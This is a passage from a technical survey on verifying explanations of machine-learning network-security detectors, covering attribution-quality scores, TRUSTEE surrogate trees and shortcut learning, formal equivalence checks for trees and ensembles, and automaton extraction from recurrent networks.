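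Whether a high sufficiency score is good or bad depends on the formula. Under the definition above, lower is better, because the named features alone should nearly reproduce the output. But elsewhere in the same paper, Dhanuka and Rastogi use "high sufficiency" to mean a good explanation. *rCamInspector* (2025), which studies classifiers that detect hidden cameras from their network traffic, reports a sufficiency of 1.00 for both SHAP and LIME on both classifiers and treats this as perfect. Under the definition above, 1.00 would be the worst possible score when the model's output is a probability.

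A third score, faithfulness correlation, uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) defines it using repeated trials. In each trial, the tester replaces the values of a random subset of features with a baseline and records the change in the model's output. The score is the correlation, across trials, between those changes and the sums of the attributions for the replaced features.

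The choice of baseline can determine the result. The toy detector scores a flow as 0.05 × duration + 0.002 × bytes sent. For the flow of 9 seconds and 200 bytes, SHAP assigned 0.05 to duration and 0.30 to bytes, while LIME assigned them 0.45 and 0.40.

| Baseline | Drop when duration is replaced | Drop when bytes are replaced | Correlation with SHAP | Correlation with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
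| Average flow | 0.05 | 0.30 | +1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0.45 | 0.40 | −1 | +1 |

With two features replaced one at a time, the correlation can only be +1 or −1, so the example exaggerates the effect. It still shows how an explainer can score better because it uses the same baseline as the test. The sign changes that El-Mahmoud and colleagues found with LIME show that scores for real detectors are also sensitive to such choices.

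Removal tests can also fail to separate good rankings from bad ones. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), a removal-based fidelity score for a random forest explained by SHAP fell from 0.858 to 0.757 as the number of removed features rose from 3 to 82, as expected if the most important features come first. For a gradient boosting model built with XGBoost, the score was 0.620 at every step. Removing the top three features changed its predictions as much as removing 82 did, so the test could not show whether the features after the third were ranked correctly.

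Removing features can also create unrealistic inputs, as SHAP and LIME do. Dembinsky and colleagues describe one way to avoid this, which is to delete the highly ranked features from the training data, train a new model and measure how much performance drops. However, this tests a different model, which can score just as well by using other features that carry the same information, even if the original detector relied on the deleted ones.

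### Randomising the model's weights

A more basic check asks whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. The tester replaces a neural network's weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and explains the same input again. If *E(f, x)* is the explanation of input *x* and *f′* is the randomised network, the test computes:

*similarity(E(f, x), E(f′, x))*

A high value is a bad sign because the randomised network no longer contains what the original learned, so an explanation that stays the same cannot be describing what was learned. For example, a heat map that stays the same might only trace the outlines in an image. In a related test, the tester trains a second network on shuffled labels and compares its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

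An explainer can pass these tests and still be wrong. For example, a program that turned the weights into meaningless scores would pass, because its scores would change completely after randomisation. Dembinsky and colleagues also describe the reverse test, in which the tester shifts all inputs by a constant and adjusts the network's first layer to cancel the shift. The network's outputs stay the same, so its explanations should too.

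Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measures of explanation quality they found into 41 groups and observed that few have clear thresholds for a good explanation. A comprehensiveness score of 0.82 can help a designer choose between two explainers on the same data, but there is no standard for deciding whether it is high enough to justify trusting a detector.

### How TRUSTEE extracts a tree

Surrogates avoid some of these difficulties because a designer can run them. In network security, the best-known tool for extracting them is TRUSTEE, which Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built to help network operators find faults in black-box models. It needs a model that it can query and a dataset, preferably the one used in training. The model first labels the whole dataset, and those labels replace the true ones. TRUSTEE then works as follows:

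1. It draws a random sample, by default 30% of the data, and splits it into a training part and a test part.
2. It trains a "student" decision tree on the training part.
3. It finds the test inputs on which the tree and the model disagree, and adds them to the data again with the model's answers. Later samples are then more likely to include them.
4. After 50 rounds of these steps, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity.
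5. It prunes that tree to the *k* branches that classify the most inputs, with ten as the suggested starting point.
6. It repeats the whole procedure ten times and returns the pruned tree that agrees most often with the other nine.

Fidelity is the F1 score for models that output labels and R-squared for models that output numbers. The designer also receives a "trust report" showing the tree, the number of inputs on each branch and the distribution of important features.

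Jacobs and colleagues added the final step of choosing among ten trees because single runs were sometimes unstable. In 50 runs on one detector, the trees mostly agreed with one another, but a few had a mean agreement of only about 80%. Choosing the most typical tree avoids such outliers but cannot correct an error that all ten trees share, because this step compares the trees with each other rather than with the model.

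Pruning can also remove useful branches. Branches that classify few inputs may represent noise, as Jacobs and colleagues argue, but in raw network traffic they may also represent rare attacks. TRUSTEE's uniform sampling assumes a balanced dataset, so a designer has to rebalance the classes first or risk losing the branches that represent these attacks.

### A tree with perfect fidelity and three bytes

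Jacobs and colleagues applied TRUSTEE to a published neural network that distinguished traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN) from other traffic. The network read the first 784 bytes of each recorded session, and its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. TRUSTEE extracted a tree with only three decisions, each about the value of one byte. The tree reproduced all of the network's outputs on the test data, for a fidelity of 1.00.

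The first decision was whether byte 49 was 17 or less. Jacobs and colleagues examined the recordings and found that all the non-VPN ones contained Ethernet headers, which carry the hardware addresses of the sending and receiving machines, but about 90% of the VPN ones did not. The same byte position therefore usually held different information in the two classes. In recordings without Ethernet headers, byte 49 gave the transport protocol, which was always 6 or 17, whereas in the others it was part of the sender's hardware address and was usually larger. The tree used bytes 43 and 47 to sort out the exceptions, including two machines whose addresses happened to have a small number at byte 49, and none of these tests had anything to do with VPNs.

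They then ran an intervention test, changing bytes 43, 47 and 49 in the VPN samples to resemble those in non-VPN samples. The tree predicted that the network would now misclassify every VPN sample, but the network's F1 score did not change. They then altered wider ranges of bytes.

| Bytes altered | Network's average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
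| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The tree was incomplete because many bytes carried the same information. A missing Ethernet header shifts everything after it, so dozens of positions differ between the two classes. A decision tree stops adding decisions once a few bytes separate the data, because the redundant bytes would not improve it, whereas the neural network could use many positions at once. The two models were indistinguishable on the original test data but disagreed on almost all of the altered VPN samples.

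In attribution terms, the three bytes were sufficient to predict the network's outputs on the test data but had zero comprehensiveness. Output fidelity alone could not reveal this. Dembinsky and colleagues list a measure called internal faithfulness, which compares the features that matter most to the surrogate with those that matter most to the model. It might have helped detect the problem here, depending on how accurate the attributions were.

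The conclusion that the network had learned a shortcut still held because it did not depend on the tree being complete. Jacobs and colleagues used the tree to find the misaligned headers, and their later tests showed that performance fell sharply when they altered that region. With the first 128 bytes altered, the network's recall was 0.555, close to a coin flip. That range probably extends beyond the headers into other content, so the fall to 0.734 with 64 bytes altered is more specific evidence. Altering 64 bytes elsewhere as a control would have shown how much of that fall came from damaging the input in general.

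### Other detectors from the 2022 study

The same study examined a random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used collection of simulated attacks that includes Heartbleed, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending back private data from its memory. TRUSTEE's tree for this forest had 899 nodes before pruning, far too many to read. Pruned to three branches, the tree identified Heartbleed by one feature, the size of the largest packet the server sent. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature from the data, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. That time was unusually long because the recorded attacker never closed the connection between requests.

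They generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection after each theft, and the forest recognised none of them. The new attacks had much shorter times but similar packet sizes. The pruned tree, read literally, would still have labelled them Heartbleed because its first decision used only packet size, so it made the detector look more robust than it was. As in the VPN case, the tree's fidelity was high (0.99), but it disagreed with the model on inputs outside the original data.

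Another model, nPrintML, used 4,480 features, each a single bit from a packet header or a marker for a missing bit. It had an F1 score of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017, and TRUSTEE's tree matched it with a fidelity of 0.999. The tree's top decisions used bits of the "time to live" field, a counter that starts at a value set by the sender's operating system and falls at each step across the internet. In the simulation, the attackers were outside the network and the benign users inside it, so the counter revealed which traffic was malicious. Jacobs and colleagues removed this field and other prominent ones, retraining the model each time. When only the optional fields of the TCP header remained, it still scored 0.990.

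To test nPrintML on another network, they recorded about 12 hours of traffic at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and labelled it using alerts from Suricata, a rule-based intrusion detection system.

| Campus traffic | Flows | nPrintML's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,337 | 0.722 |
| Denial of service | 1,344 | 0.000 |
| Port scan | 1,366 | 0.130 |
| Average | | 0.282 |

Suricata makes mistakes too, so some labels may be wrong, but label errors are unlikely to explain a fall from 0.999 to 0.282. The tree also helped to explain why the model caught so few port scans. The model recognised a scan by the absence of a second packet, but most scans on the campus network had a second packet. The CTU-13 tutorial lacked this kind of test on outside traffic.

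Kitsune, the last of the four models the paper analyses in detail, learns what normal traffic looks like and gives each packet an anomaly score. On a recording of the Mirai botnet, a pruned tree with a fidelity of 0.94 showed that the score depended mainly on the packet rate. Jacobs and colleagues spread out the attack packets to keep the rate low, and the scores fell to the level of benign traffic. They noted that this result on the Mirai recording does not show that Kitsune would miss other attacks.

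### Later tests of TRUSTEE and SHAP

The 2022 trees had fidelities of 0.99 or 1.00 before pruning, but later results varied much more. In *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art … Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kumar and Thing (2024) ran TRUSTEE on Kitsune and three other neural-network detectors, using the Mirai recording and CIC-IDS-2017. The table gives the trees' R-squared fidelity.

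| Detector | Mirai, full tree | Mirai, pruned | CIC-IDS-2017, full tree | CIC-IDS-2017, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 | 0.721 | 0.843 | 0.919 |
| ENIDrift | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.929 | 0.530 |
| HELAD | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| HorusEye | −1.365 | 0.000 | −0.956 | −0.018 |

For Kitsune on Mirai, Jacobs and colleagues obtained a fidelity of 0.99, but Kumar and Thing later obtained 0.786. The gap may be due to sampling, since Jacobs and colleagues used a balanced subset of 300,000 packets, while Kumar and Thing sampled from the original recording, which is mostly attack traffic. A fidelity score depends on the sample and procedure as well as the detector.

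Larger trees were not always more faithful. The full Mirai tree for Kitsune had 133,377 nodes but still failed to account for about a fifth of the variation in Kitsune's scores. On CIC-IDS-2017, pruning Kitsune's tree from 78,819 nodes to a few dozen raised its fidelity, which suggests that the full tree had fitted noise. On Mirai, pruning reduced the trees for ENIDrift and HorusEye to a single node, so they gave every packet the same score and explained nothing. HELAD's trees had a fidelity of exactly zero in all four settings, although one had 26,289 nodes. These identical results may reflect how Kumar and Thing adapted HELAD's code to work with TRUSTEE.

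A small tree with fair fidelity can also be unreadable. The full Mirai tree for ENIDrift had only five nodes, but it split on features called f44 and f9. These are coordinates in a learned numerical representation of packets, so an analyst cannot judge whether they should matter.

Kumar and Thing then compared TRUSTEE with SHAP. They took the inputs that reached one leaf of a tree, listed the features on the path to that leaf, and calculated the share of those features that also ranked among SHAP's most influential ones for the same inputs. On Mirai, they reported averages over three such groups of 0.381 for HorusEye, 0.167 for Kitsune and 0.0 for ENIDrift. However, the three scores listed for Kitsune, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, average 0.367, which would put it almost level with HorusEye. SHAP required too much computation to run on HELAD.

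Some disagreement between SHAP and TRUSTEE is natural, because SHAP describes contributions to the outputs for one group of inputs, while TRUSTEE searches for decisions that separate all the data. But agreement was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. It was highest for HorusEye, whose full tree predicted the detector's scores worse than a constant would have. Two explanations can therefore name the same features even when one describes the model poorly.

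Kumar and Thing suggest choosing a detector by a weighted average of its detection performance and its TRUSTEE fidelity. Their own tests are a reason for caution. When they spread out the Mirai attack packets, as in the 2022 study, HorusEye's scores fell less than Kitsune's and HELAD's barely changed, while the result for ENIDrift was unclear. Kitsune had the highest fidelity on that recording and the clearest dependence on packet rate. Its high fidelity made this weakness easier to find, but would also raise its weighted average.

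## Equivalence: agreement on every input

TRUSTEE's tree for the VPN detector matched the network on every test sample, but disagreed with it on almost every VPN sample once Jacobs and colleagues had changed three bytes. An equivalent surrogate cannot fail in this way if the changed inputs belong to the domain. A surrogate *h* is equivalent to a detector *g* on a domain *D* if:

*g(x) = h(x) for every x in D*

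Two models are not equivalent if their outputs differ on even one input in *D*. Matching outputs prove equivalence only if someone has checked every input in *D*. Otherwise, the proof has to be based on the structure of the two models.

### The choice of domain

The two-tree detector from the source-port example flags a flow only if it has five or more packets and comes from a port below 1,100. Which rule is equivalent to the detector depends on the domain.

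| Domain | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|
| All flows | Malicious if the flow has five or more packets and a source port below 1,100 |
| Flows from ports below 1,100 | Malicious if the flow has five or more packets |
| Flows from ports 1,100 and above | Always benign |

All three claims of equivalence are true, but the last would badly mislead a designer who did not know its domain.

A domain that covers all possible feature values includes impossible rows of the kind that SHAP and LIME can create. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) gives the example of a patient recorded as both male and pregnant. A surrogate that is equivalent on the whole domain has to copy the model's arbitrary behaviour on such rows, which makes it larger. To exclude these rows, the designer must write rules for valid inputs, but a mistaken rule could also exclude real traffic from the guarantee.

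### Tolerance, probability and over-approximation

Three weaker relations are easier to establish. Agreement within a tolerance suits models that output scores:

*|g(x) − h(x)| ≤ ε for every x in D*

If both models flag flows that score 0.5 or more and ε is 0.02, they can disagree only on flows that the detector scores between 0.48 and 0.52. The relation does not limit how many flows fall in that range, and an attacker who can see the scores may try to craft flows that do.

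Agreement with high probability limits how often the verdicts differ when inputs come from a distribution *P*:

*Pr[g(x) ≠ h(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from P*

This relation allows the surrogate to be wrong about every instance of a rare attack.

An over-approximation *H* gives a set of possible outputs for each input, and the detector's actual output always belongs to that set:

*g(x) ∈ H(x) for every x in D*

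For the two-tree detector, *H* might allow only "benign" for flows of fewer than five packets and either "benign" or "malicious" for all others. From *H* alone, a designer can prove that the detector never flags a short flow, so an attacker who keeps every flow short will escape detection. But the designer cannot prove from *H* that the detector flags any particular long flow. If a property fails on *H*, the designer still has to run the detector, because the failure may involve an output that *H* allows but the detector does not produce. A description that allows both verdicts for every flow is also a valid over-approximation, but a designer can prove nothing useful from it.

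### What random testing can establish

Random testing can support a claim of agreement with high probability. Suppose that a surrogate and a detector disagree on a share *d* of the flows in some distribution. The chance that *n* independent flows all match is (1 − *d*)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−*dn*). To rule out a disagreement rate of ε or more with confidence 1 − δ, the designer therefore needs this many matching flows and no mismatches:

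*n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε*

For a rate of 0.1% and 95% confidence, this is 2.9957 / 0.001, or 2,996 flows after rounding up.

| Disagreement rate to rule out | Flows needed, 95% confidence | Flows needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 461 |
| 0.1% | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million | About 46 million |

The formula does not depend on the number of features or the type of model, so it works for any detector the designer can query. However, the surrogate that flags nothing disagrees with its detector on only 0.01% of flows, so it has a 74% chance of passing a test on 2,996 flows.

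The designer must also choose the surrogate before drawing the sample. A designer who tests ten surrogates and wants 95% confidence in all the results together can set δ to 0.005 for each, which raises the requirement to 5,299 flows per surrogate. Like any fidelity score, the result applies only to flows from the sampled distribution, not to inputs an attacker seeks out.

### Identical verdicts from different computations

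Two models can be equivalent and still work differently inside. Suppose tree A checks the source port first, and checks the packet count only if the port is below 1,100. Tree B checks the packet count first, and checks the port only if the count is five or more. Both trees classify every flow the same way as the original two-tree detector. For a flow of three packets from port 1,703, tree A reaches "benign" because of the port and tree B because of the packet count. The original detector reaches it by adding −1 and −3.

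An equivalent surrogate therefore shows which verdict the detector gives, but not how the detector computes it. Claims about internal computation, such as those about circuits in language models, need separate evidence.

Two detectors can also give the same verdicts but different scores. If the second tree in the detector gave long flows +0.9 instead of +0.5, their totals would change from 1.5 and −0.5 to 1.9 and −0.1. At a threshold of zero, every verdict would stay the same. If an operator raised the threshold to 1.6 to reduce false alarms, the original detector would flag nothing, but the altered one would still flag long flows from low ports. A proof of equivalent verdicts therefore has to be repeated whenever the threshold changes.

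### Comparing two decision trees

A program can quickly check whether two decision trees agree on every input. The algorithm in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) compares each leaf of one tree with every leaf of the other that has a different label. Each leaf covers the inputs that satisfy all the conditions on its path. If any input can reach both leaves in a pair, it is a counterexample. If no such pair overlaps, the trees are equivalent.

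Trees A and B have three leaves each, one malicious and two benign, so there are four pairs to check.

| Leaf of tree A | Leaf of tree B | Why they cannot overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious: port below 1,100, five or more packets | Benign: fewer than five packets | Packet counts conflict |
| Malicious: port below 1,100, five or more packets | Benign: five or more packets, port 1,100 or above | Ports conflict |
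| Benign: port 1,100 or above | Malicious: five or more packets, port below 1,100 | Ports conflict |
| Benign: port below 1,100, fewer than five packets | Malicious: five or more packets, port below 1,100 | Packet counts conflict |

The trees are equivalent. If tree B's port threshold were 1,200, the leaves in the third row would overlap, and a flow of eight packets from port 1,150 would be a counterexample.

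The running time grows polynomially with the size of the trees. On a laptop, a Python version took 3.7 seconds to compare trees of 1,203 nodes and 469 seconds to compare trees of 6,003 nodes. An earlier method, which first reduced each tree to a smallest possible logical formula, had not finished after 150,000 seconds on a tree of 45 nodes. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev designed these trees to be hard for the earlier method, so the gap would usually be smaller.

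Some other representations make the comparison even simpler because each function has only one form. One example is the reduced ordered binary decision diagram, which tests features in a fixed order and merges the repeated parts of a tree. Two such diagrams with the same feature order are equivalent exactly when they are identical.

These methods need both models in a suitable form. A designer could therefore use the leaf comparison to check whether two of TRUSTEE's trees are equivalent, but not whether either tree is equivalent to the neural network that TRUSTEE queried.

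### One tree in place of a forest

A random forest is harder to compare with a tree because its output depends on a vote among its trees. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer developed a way to build an equivalent tree, which they call a born-again tree, directly from the forest.

Every tree in the forest splits features at thresholds. Together, these thresholds divide the feature space into box-shaped cells, and the forest gives the same output for every input in a cell. The two-tree detector has one threshold for the port and one for the packet count, so it has four cells. A forest with twelve features and nine thresholds for each would have 10¹² cells.

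The algorithm looks for the shallowest tree that gives the right verdict in every cell. For a region made up of cells with the same verdict, the answer is a single leaf. For any other region, the algorithm considers ways to split it in two, finds the shallowest tree for each half, and chooses the split with the smallest result:

*depth(region) = 1 + min over splits of max(depth(left half), depth(right half))*

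The algorithm stores the answer for each region, since different sequences of splits often lead to the same region, and uses bounds to skip splits that cannot improve the result. A variant minimises the number of leaves instead of the depth.

Vidal and colleagues tested the method on forests of ten trees, each at most three levels deep, for six datasets. The table gives the average number of leaves over ten runs for three of the datasets and for all six together.

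| Dataset | Whole forest | Shallowest equivalent tree | Same tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTRU2 | 42.6 | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| FICO | 47.3 | 71.3 | 15.8 |
| Breast-Cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 |
| Average of all six | 51.2 | 567.0 | 32.8 |

A surrogate can be equivalent to a model without being interpretable. For HTRU2, the equivalent tree was simpler than the forest. For Breast-Cancer, however, even the version with the fewest leaves averaged 890, too many for a person to follow.

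The last column shows the result of removing every split that had no training samples on one side. Average accuracy on new samples fell only from 0.804 to 0.803, but the pruned trees may no longer match the forests in regions without training samples. These regions matter in security because attackers look for unfamiliar inputs.

Finding the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard, and so is checking whether a proposed tree matches the forest. The search for the shallowest tree took 39 seconds on average for Breast-Cancer and less than a second for each of the other datasets. Minimising the number of leaves took 23 minutes for Breast-Cancer. A faster version chooses splits by sampling 1,000 cells in each region. When the forest classifies all the sampled cells the same way, an integer programming solver either proves that it classifies the rest that way too or finds a cell where it does not.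 This version took 0.28 seconds on average, and its trees are still equivalent to the forests, but they were about 23% deeper than the shallowest possible.

NP-hardness describes the worst case. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that better algorithms and hardware have made leading solvers for problems of this type between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

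### Smaller forests with the same verdicts

Later methods keep the form of an ensemble but remove unneeded trees. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (Emine, Forel and colleagues, 2024) introduced FIPE, which alternates between two programs. The "pruner" reweights the trees, setting as many weights as possible to zero while keeping the verdicts on a finite list of inputs the same. The "oracle" then searches the whole feature space for an input on which the smaller ensemble and the original disagree. It looks for a combination of leaves, one from each tree, that some input can reach and that produces different verdicts. If it finds such an input, the pruner adds it to the list and tries again. If the oracle proves that none exists, the two ensembles are equivalent.

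The loop always ends because trees divide the space into finitely many cells. FIPE reduced boosted ensembles of 50 trees to an average of 9 trees for HTRU2 and 35 for a housing dataset. For the Ionosphere dataset, FIPE took 4,475 seconds to find the smallest ensemble, while an approximate version of the pruner reached the same average size, 27 trees, in 132 seconds. The approximation affects only the size of the ensemble, since the oracle still checks every input. A weighted vote among 27 trees remains hard to read, so FIPE may help a designer mainly by leaving less for other verification tools to analyse.

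*PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) reduces the work by choosing a smaller domain. It estimates how plausible each input is with a simple probability model, fitted to the training data, in which each feature depends directly on at most one other. It then uses a separate calibration sample to set a limit on implausibility. With 999 calibration inputs and a parameter α of 0.05, the limit is the 950th-lowest implausibility score. A future input from the same source has at least a 95% probability of falling within the limit. The oracle searches for counterexamples only among inputs within the limit.

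PINE therefore guarantees exact equivalence inside a region and gives a probability that future inputs will fall within it. On a two-dimensional example, FIPE reduced an ensemble from 30 trees to 11 and PINE reduced it to 4, with similar fidelity. If traffic changes after deployment, the 95% figure may no longer hold, but the equivalence inside the region still holds. An operator can compute each new flow's score to check whether the guarantee covers it. Attackers' inputs may often fall outside the region, because the method excludes unusual inputs.

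### Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network

Some detectors take sequences as input, such as the events in a log. A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and updates its state, a list of numbers, after each item. A deterministic finite automaton also updates a state after each item, but it has only finitely many states, each labelled "accept" or "reject". A person can draw a small automaton on paper and trace any sequence through it.

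*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) extracts automata with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton by sending two kinds of query to a "teacher". A membership query requests the label of one sequence. An equivalence query proposes an automaton, which the teacher must either accept as correct or answer with a counterexample.

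Suppose a network reads login events, where F is a failure and S is a success, and raises an alert once two failures have occurred in a row. L* begins with membership queries for the empty sequence, F and S. The network raises no alert for any of them, so L* proposes an automaton with one state that never raises an alert. The teacher returns the counterexample FF. L* must now distinguish sequences by whether one more failure would cause an alert, as well as by whether they already raise one. It makes further membership queries and records the answers in a table.

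| Events so far | Alert now? | Alert after one more F? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 1 |
| S | No | No | 1 |
| F | No | Yes | 2 |
| FS | No | No | 1 |
| FF | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| FFF | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| FFS | Yes | Yes | 3 |

Sequences with the same answers share a state. The table also gives the transitions. For example, F leads from state 2 to state 3, and S leads from state 2 back to state 1. L* proposes this three-state automaton, which is correct for the intended rule. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) describes the same procedure for machines with more than two output labels.

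A network can answer membership queries by classifying the sequence, but it has no direct way to answer equivalence queries. Weiss and colleagues answer them by comparing the proposed automaton with a finite abstraction of the network:

1. They divide the network's possible states into a small number of groups and treat each group as one state of a second automaton. The first network state found in a group determines that group's label and transitions.
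2. They explore the two automata together, starting with short sequences.
3. If the network and the proposed automaton label a sequence differently, they return it to L* as a counterexample.
4. If one group corresponds to two different states of the proposed automaton, they find a continuation that should separate those states and run it through the network. The result is either a counterexample or proof that the group is too coarse, in which case they split it.
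5. If the exploration ends without a conflict, they accept the proposed automaton.

### What acceptance means

Every counterexample from this procedure is genuine, because the network has labelled the sequence. Each state in the extracted automaton also reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour, so the automaton is never more complicated than necessary. However, Weiss and colleagues state that agreement between the automaton and the abstraction does not guarantee that the automaton is equivalent to the network. In their security survey, Nadeem and colleagues nevertheless describe the extracted automata as equivalent to the networks.

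The login example shows how an error could survive. Suppose the network's memory of an alert fades slightly with each success, so the alert disappears after 50 successes in a row. The network's states after FF and FFS would be almost the same, and the abstraction could put them in one group. The exploration would then find no conflict and would stop before the alert disappeared. The procedure would accept the three-state automaton, which mislabels FF followed by 50 successes. Random testing would probably miss the error too, because fewer than one in a hundred trillion random sequences of 60 events contain such a run.

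In tests on 54 networks that had learned small random languages, the procedure accepted an automaton for exactly the intended language in 36 cases. In another case, it stopped at a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. Adriaensen and Maene's results for transformers, which read sequences without a recurrent state, show this kind of mismatch more clearly. One of their tasks was to track a position on a row of three squares. In all three runs, the procedure accepted the correct automaton for the task within about a fifth of a second, but the transformers agreed with that automaton only 95% of the time on the last ten positions of sequences of length 100.

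Searching for counterexamples is still a good way to find faults. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training samples and 2,000 test samples correctly. Within seconds, the procedure found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem". Random sampling found no new counterexamples in 400 seconds. The extraction failed, however, because the last automaton before the time limit had 134 states and predicted the network's labels on the training data little better than chance.

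For a network trained to recognise balanced parentheses, the procedure produced an automaton that handled eight levels of nesting and matched the network on 99.98% of the training set. When random sampling replaced the abstraction, the automaton handled only two levels and matched the network on 87.12% of the set.

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Greydanus and Fern, 2018) uses a different method for control policies, which choose actions instead of labels. The method inserts components that force a network's state and observations into a finite set of codes, then builds a finite-state machine from the codes. One machine played the video game Pong perfectly with three memory states. This score does not show that the machine would choose the same action as the original network in every situation.

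A proof may also cover only the extracted machine and not the network itself. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) describes small recurrent models trained to do arithmetic by reading and writing symbols on a grid. The models saw additions of numbers with at most three digits during training and could then add numbers with 5,000 digits. The paper extracts finite-state machines from the models and proves that these machines follow the intended algorithms exactly for numbers of any length. The same claim about the neural models depends on further assumptions about their numerical stability, which the paper supports with experiments.

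### Limits on what any algorithm can decide

No algorithm can correctly answer every equivalence query about recurrent networks. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) shows that equivalence between two recurrent language models of a common type is undecidable in this sense. These models assign a probability to each sequence, use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and can store numbers with unlimited precision.

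*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that equivalence between such a network and a probabilistic automaton is also undecidable. For any computer program, the proof constructs a network that simulates it, one step for each symbol the network reads. While the program runs, the network and a single-state automaton both give a sequence of *n* symbols the weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. If the program stops, their weights begin to differ. The two are therefore equivalent exactly when the program runs forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

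A designer might settle for checking agreement on sequences of up to *m* symbols. An algorithm could then check them all, so the problem is decidable, but Marzouk and de la Higuera showed that it is EXP-hard when *m* is given in binary, where each extra digit roughly doubles the maximum length. Unlike NP-hard problems, which might still turn out to have efficient algorithms, EXP-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

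Agreement within a tolerance can be easier to decide. If each model's probabilities for all sequences add up to 1, an algorithm can list sequences until the list holds more than 99% of the probability in both models. Every remaining sequence then has a probability below 1% in both models, so the models cannot differ by more than one percentage point on any of them. The algorithm only needs to compare the models on the listed sequences, although the list may be extremely long.

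These results have a limited scope. They concern models that assign probabilities, whereas a detector does something closer to selecting the sequences that a network scores above a threshold. Marzouk and de la Higuera left open whether an algorithm can compare that set of sequences with an ordinary automaton. Real networks also store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states, and an algorithm could in principle check them all. But a network with 50 state values of 32 bits each could have up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states. Even with two-bit values, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network stays within a tolerance of a probabilistic automaton on sequences of limited length.

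| Models to compare | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Two decision trees | Polynomial time |
| Two deterministic finite automata | Polynomial time |
| Two reduced ordered binary decision diagrams | Polynomial time |
| A decision tree and a tree ensemble | NP-hard, but often practical for small ensembles |
| A ReLU recurrent language model and a probabilistic automaton, sequences up to length *m* | EXP-hard |
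| The same two models, sequences of any length | Undecidable |

Deterministic finite automata are easy to compare because each one has a unique smallest form. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) explains that two sequences lead to the same state of this smallest automaton exactly when there is no continuation that, added to both, makes the automaton accept one and reject the other. The table for the login events uses this principle.

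Equivalence is decidable for detectors that classify a network flow from a fixed list of features. A tree ensemble's output is constant on each of finitely many cells, and a ReLU network without recurrence is linear on each of finitely many pieces, so a solver can compare either with a decision tree. Whether the solver finishes in a useful time depends on the size of the models and the number of features.

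## Explanations proved for a single decision

An analyst judging one alert does not need a surrogate that matches the detector everywhere. It may be enough to know which facts about this file or flow settled the verdict, and a solver can sometimes prove that. Researchers call the result an abductive explanation: a set of features that, held at their present values, forces the same output whatever the other features do. For a detector *f*, an input *v*, a domain *D* and a set of features *X*, the condition is:

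*for every x in D: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = f(v)*

The set of all features always satisfies this guarantee, so only small sets are informative. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) call an explanation minimal if dropping any one feature breaks the guarantee, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer features.

### A malware tree with three features

Suppose a decision tree with five leaves checks whether a program imports network functions, then whether it has a valid signature, and then, if necessary, whether it is packed (compressed to hide its contents).

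| Network functions | Valid signature | Packed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not checked | Benign |
| Yes | No | Not checked | Malicious |
| No | Yes | Not checked | Benign |
| No | No | Yes | Malicious |
| No | No | No | Benign |

A packed, unsigned file without network functions reaches the fourth leaf. To find an explanation, hold all three features and try releasing them one at a time:

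1. Release network functions. An unsigned, packed file can reach only the second and fourth leaves, which are both malicious, so this feature can stay free.
2. Release packing as well. The file can now reach the fifth leaf, which is benign, so packing must be held.
3. Release the signature instead. A signed file is always benign, so the signature must be held too.

The explanation is "unsigned and packed". The file's path through the tree also checks for network functions, so a person who listed every condition on the path would include one that the verdict did not need.

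The order in which features are released can change the explanation. For example, the tree classifies a signed, unpacked file without network functions as benign. Releasing the signature first leads to "unpacked and no network functions", which is minimal but not the minimum. Releasing the other two features first leads to "signed", which is the minimum.

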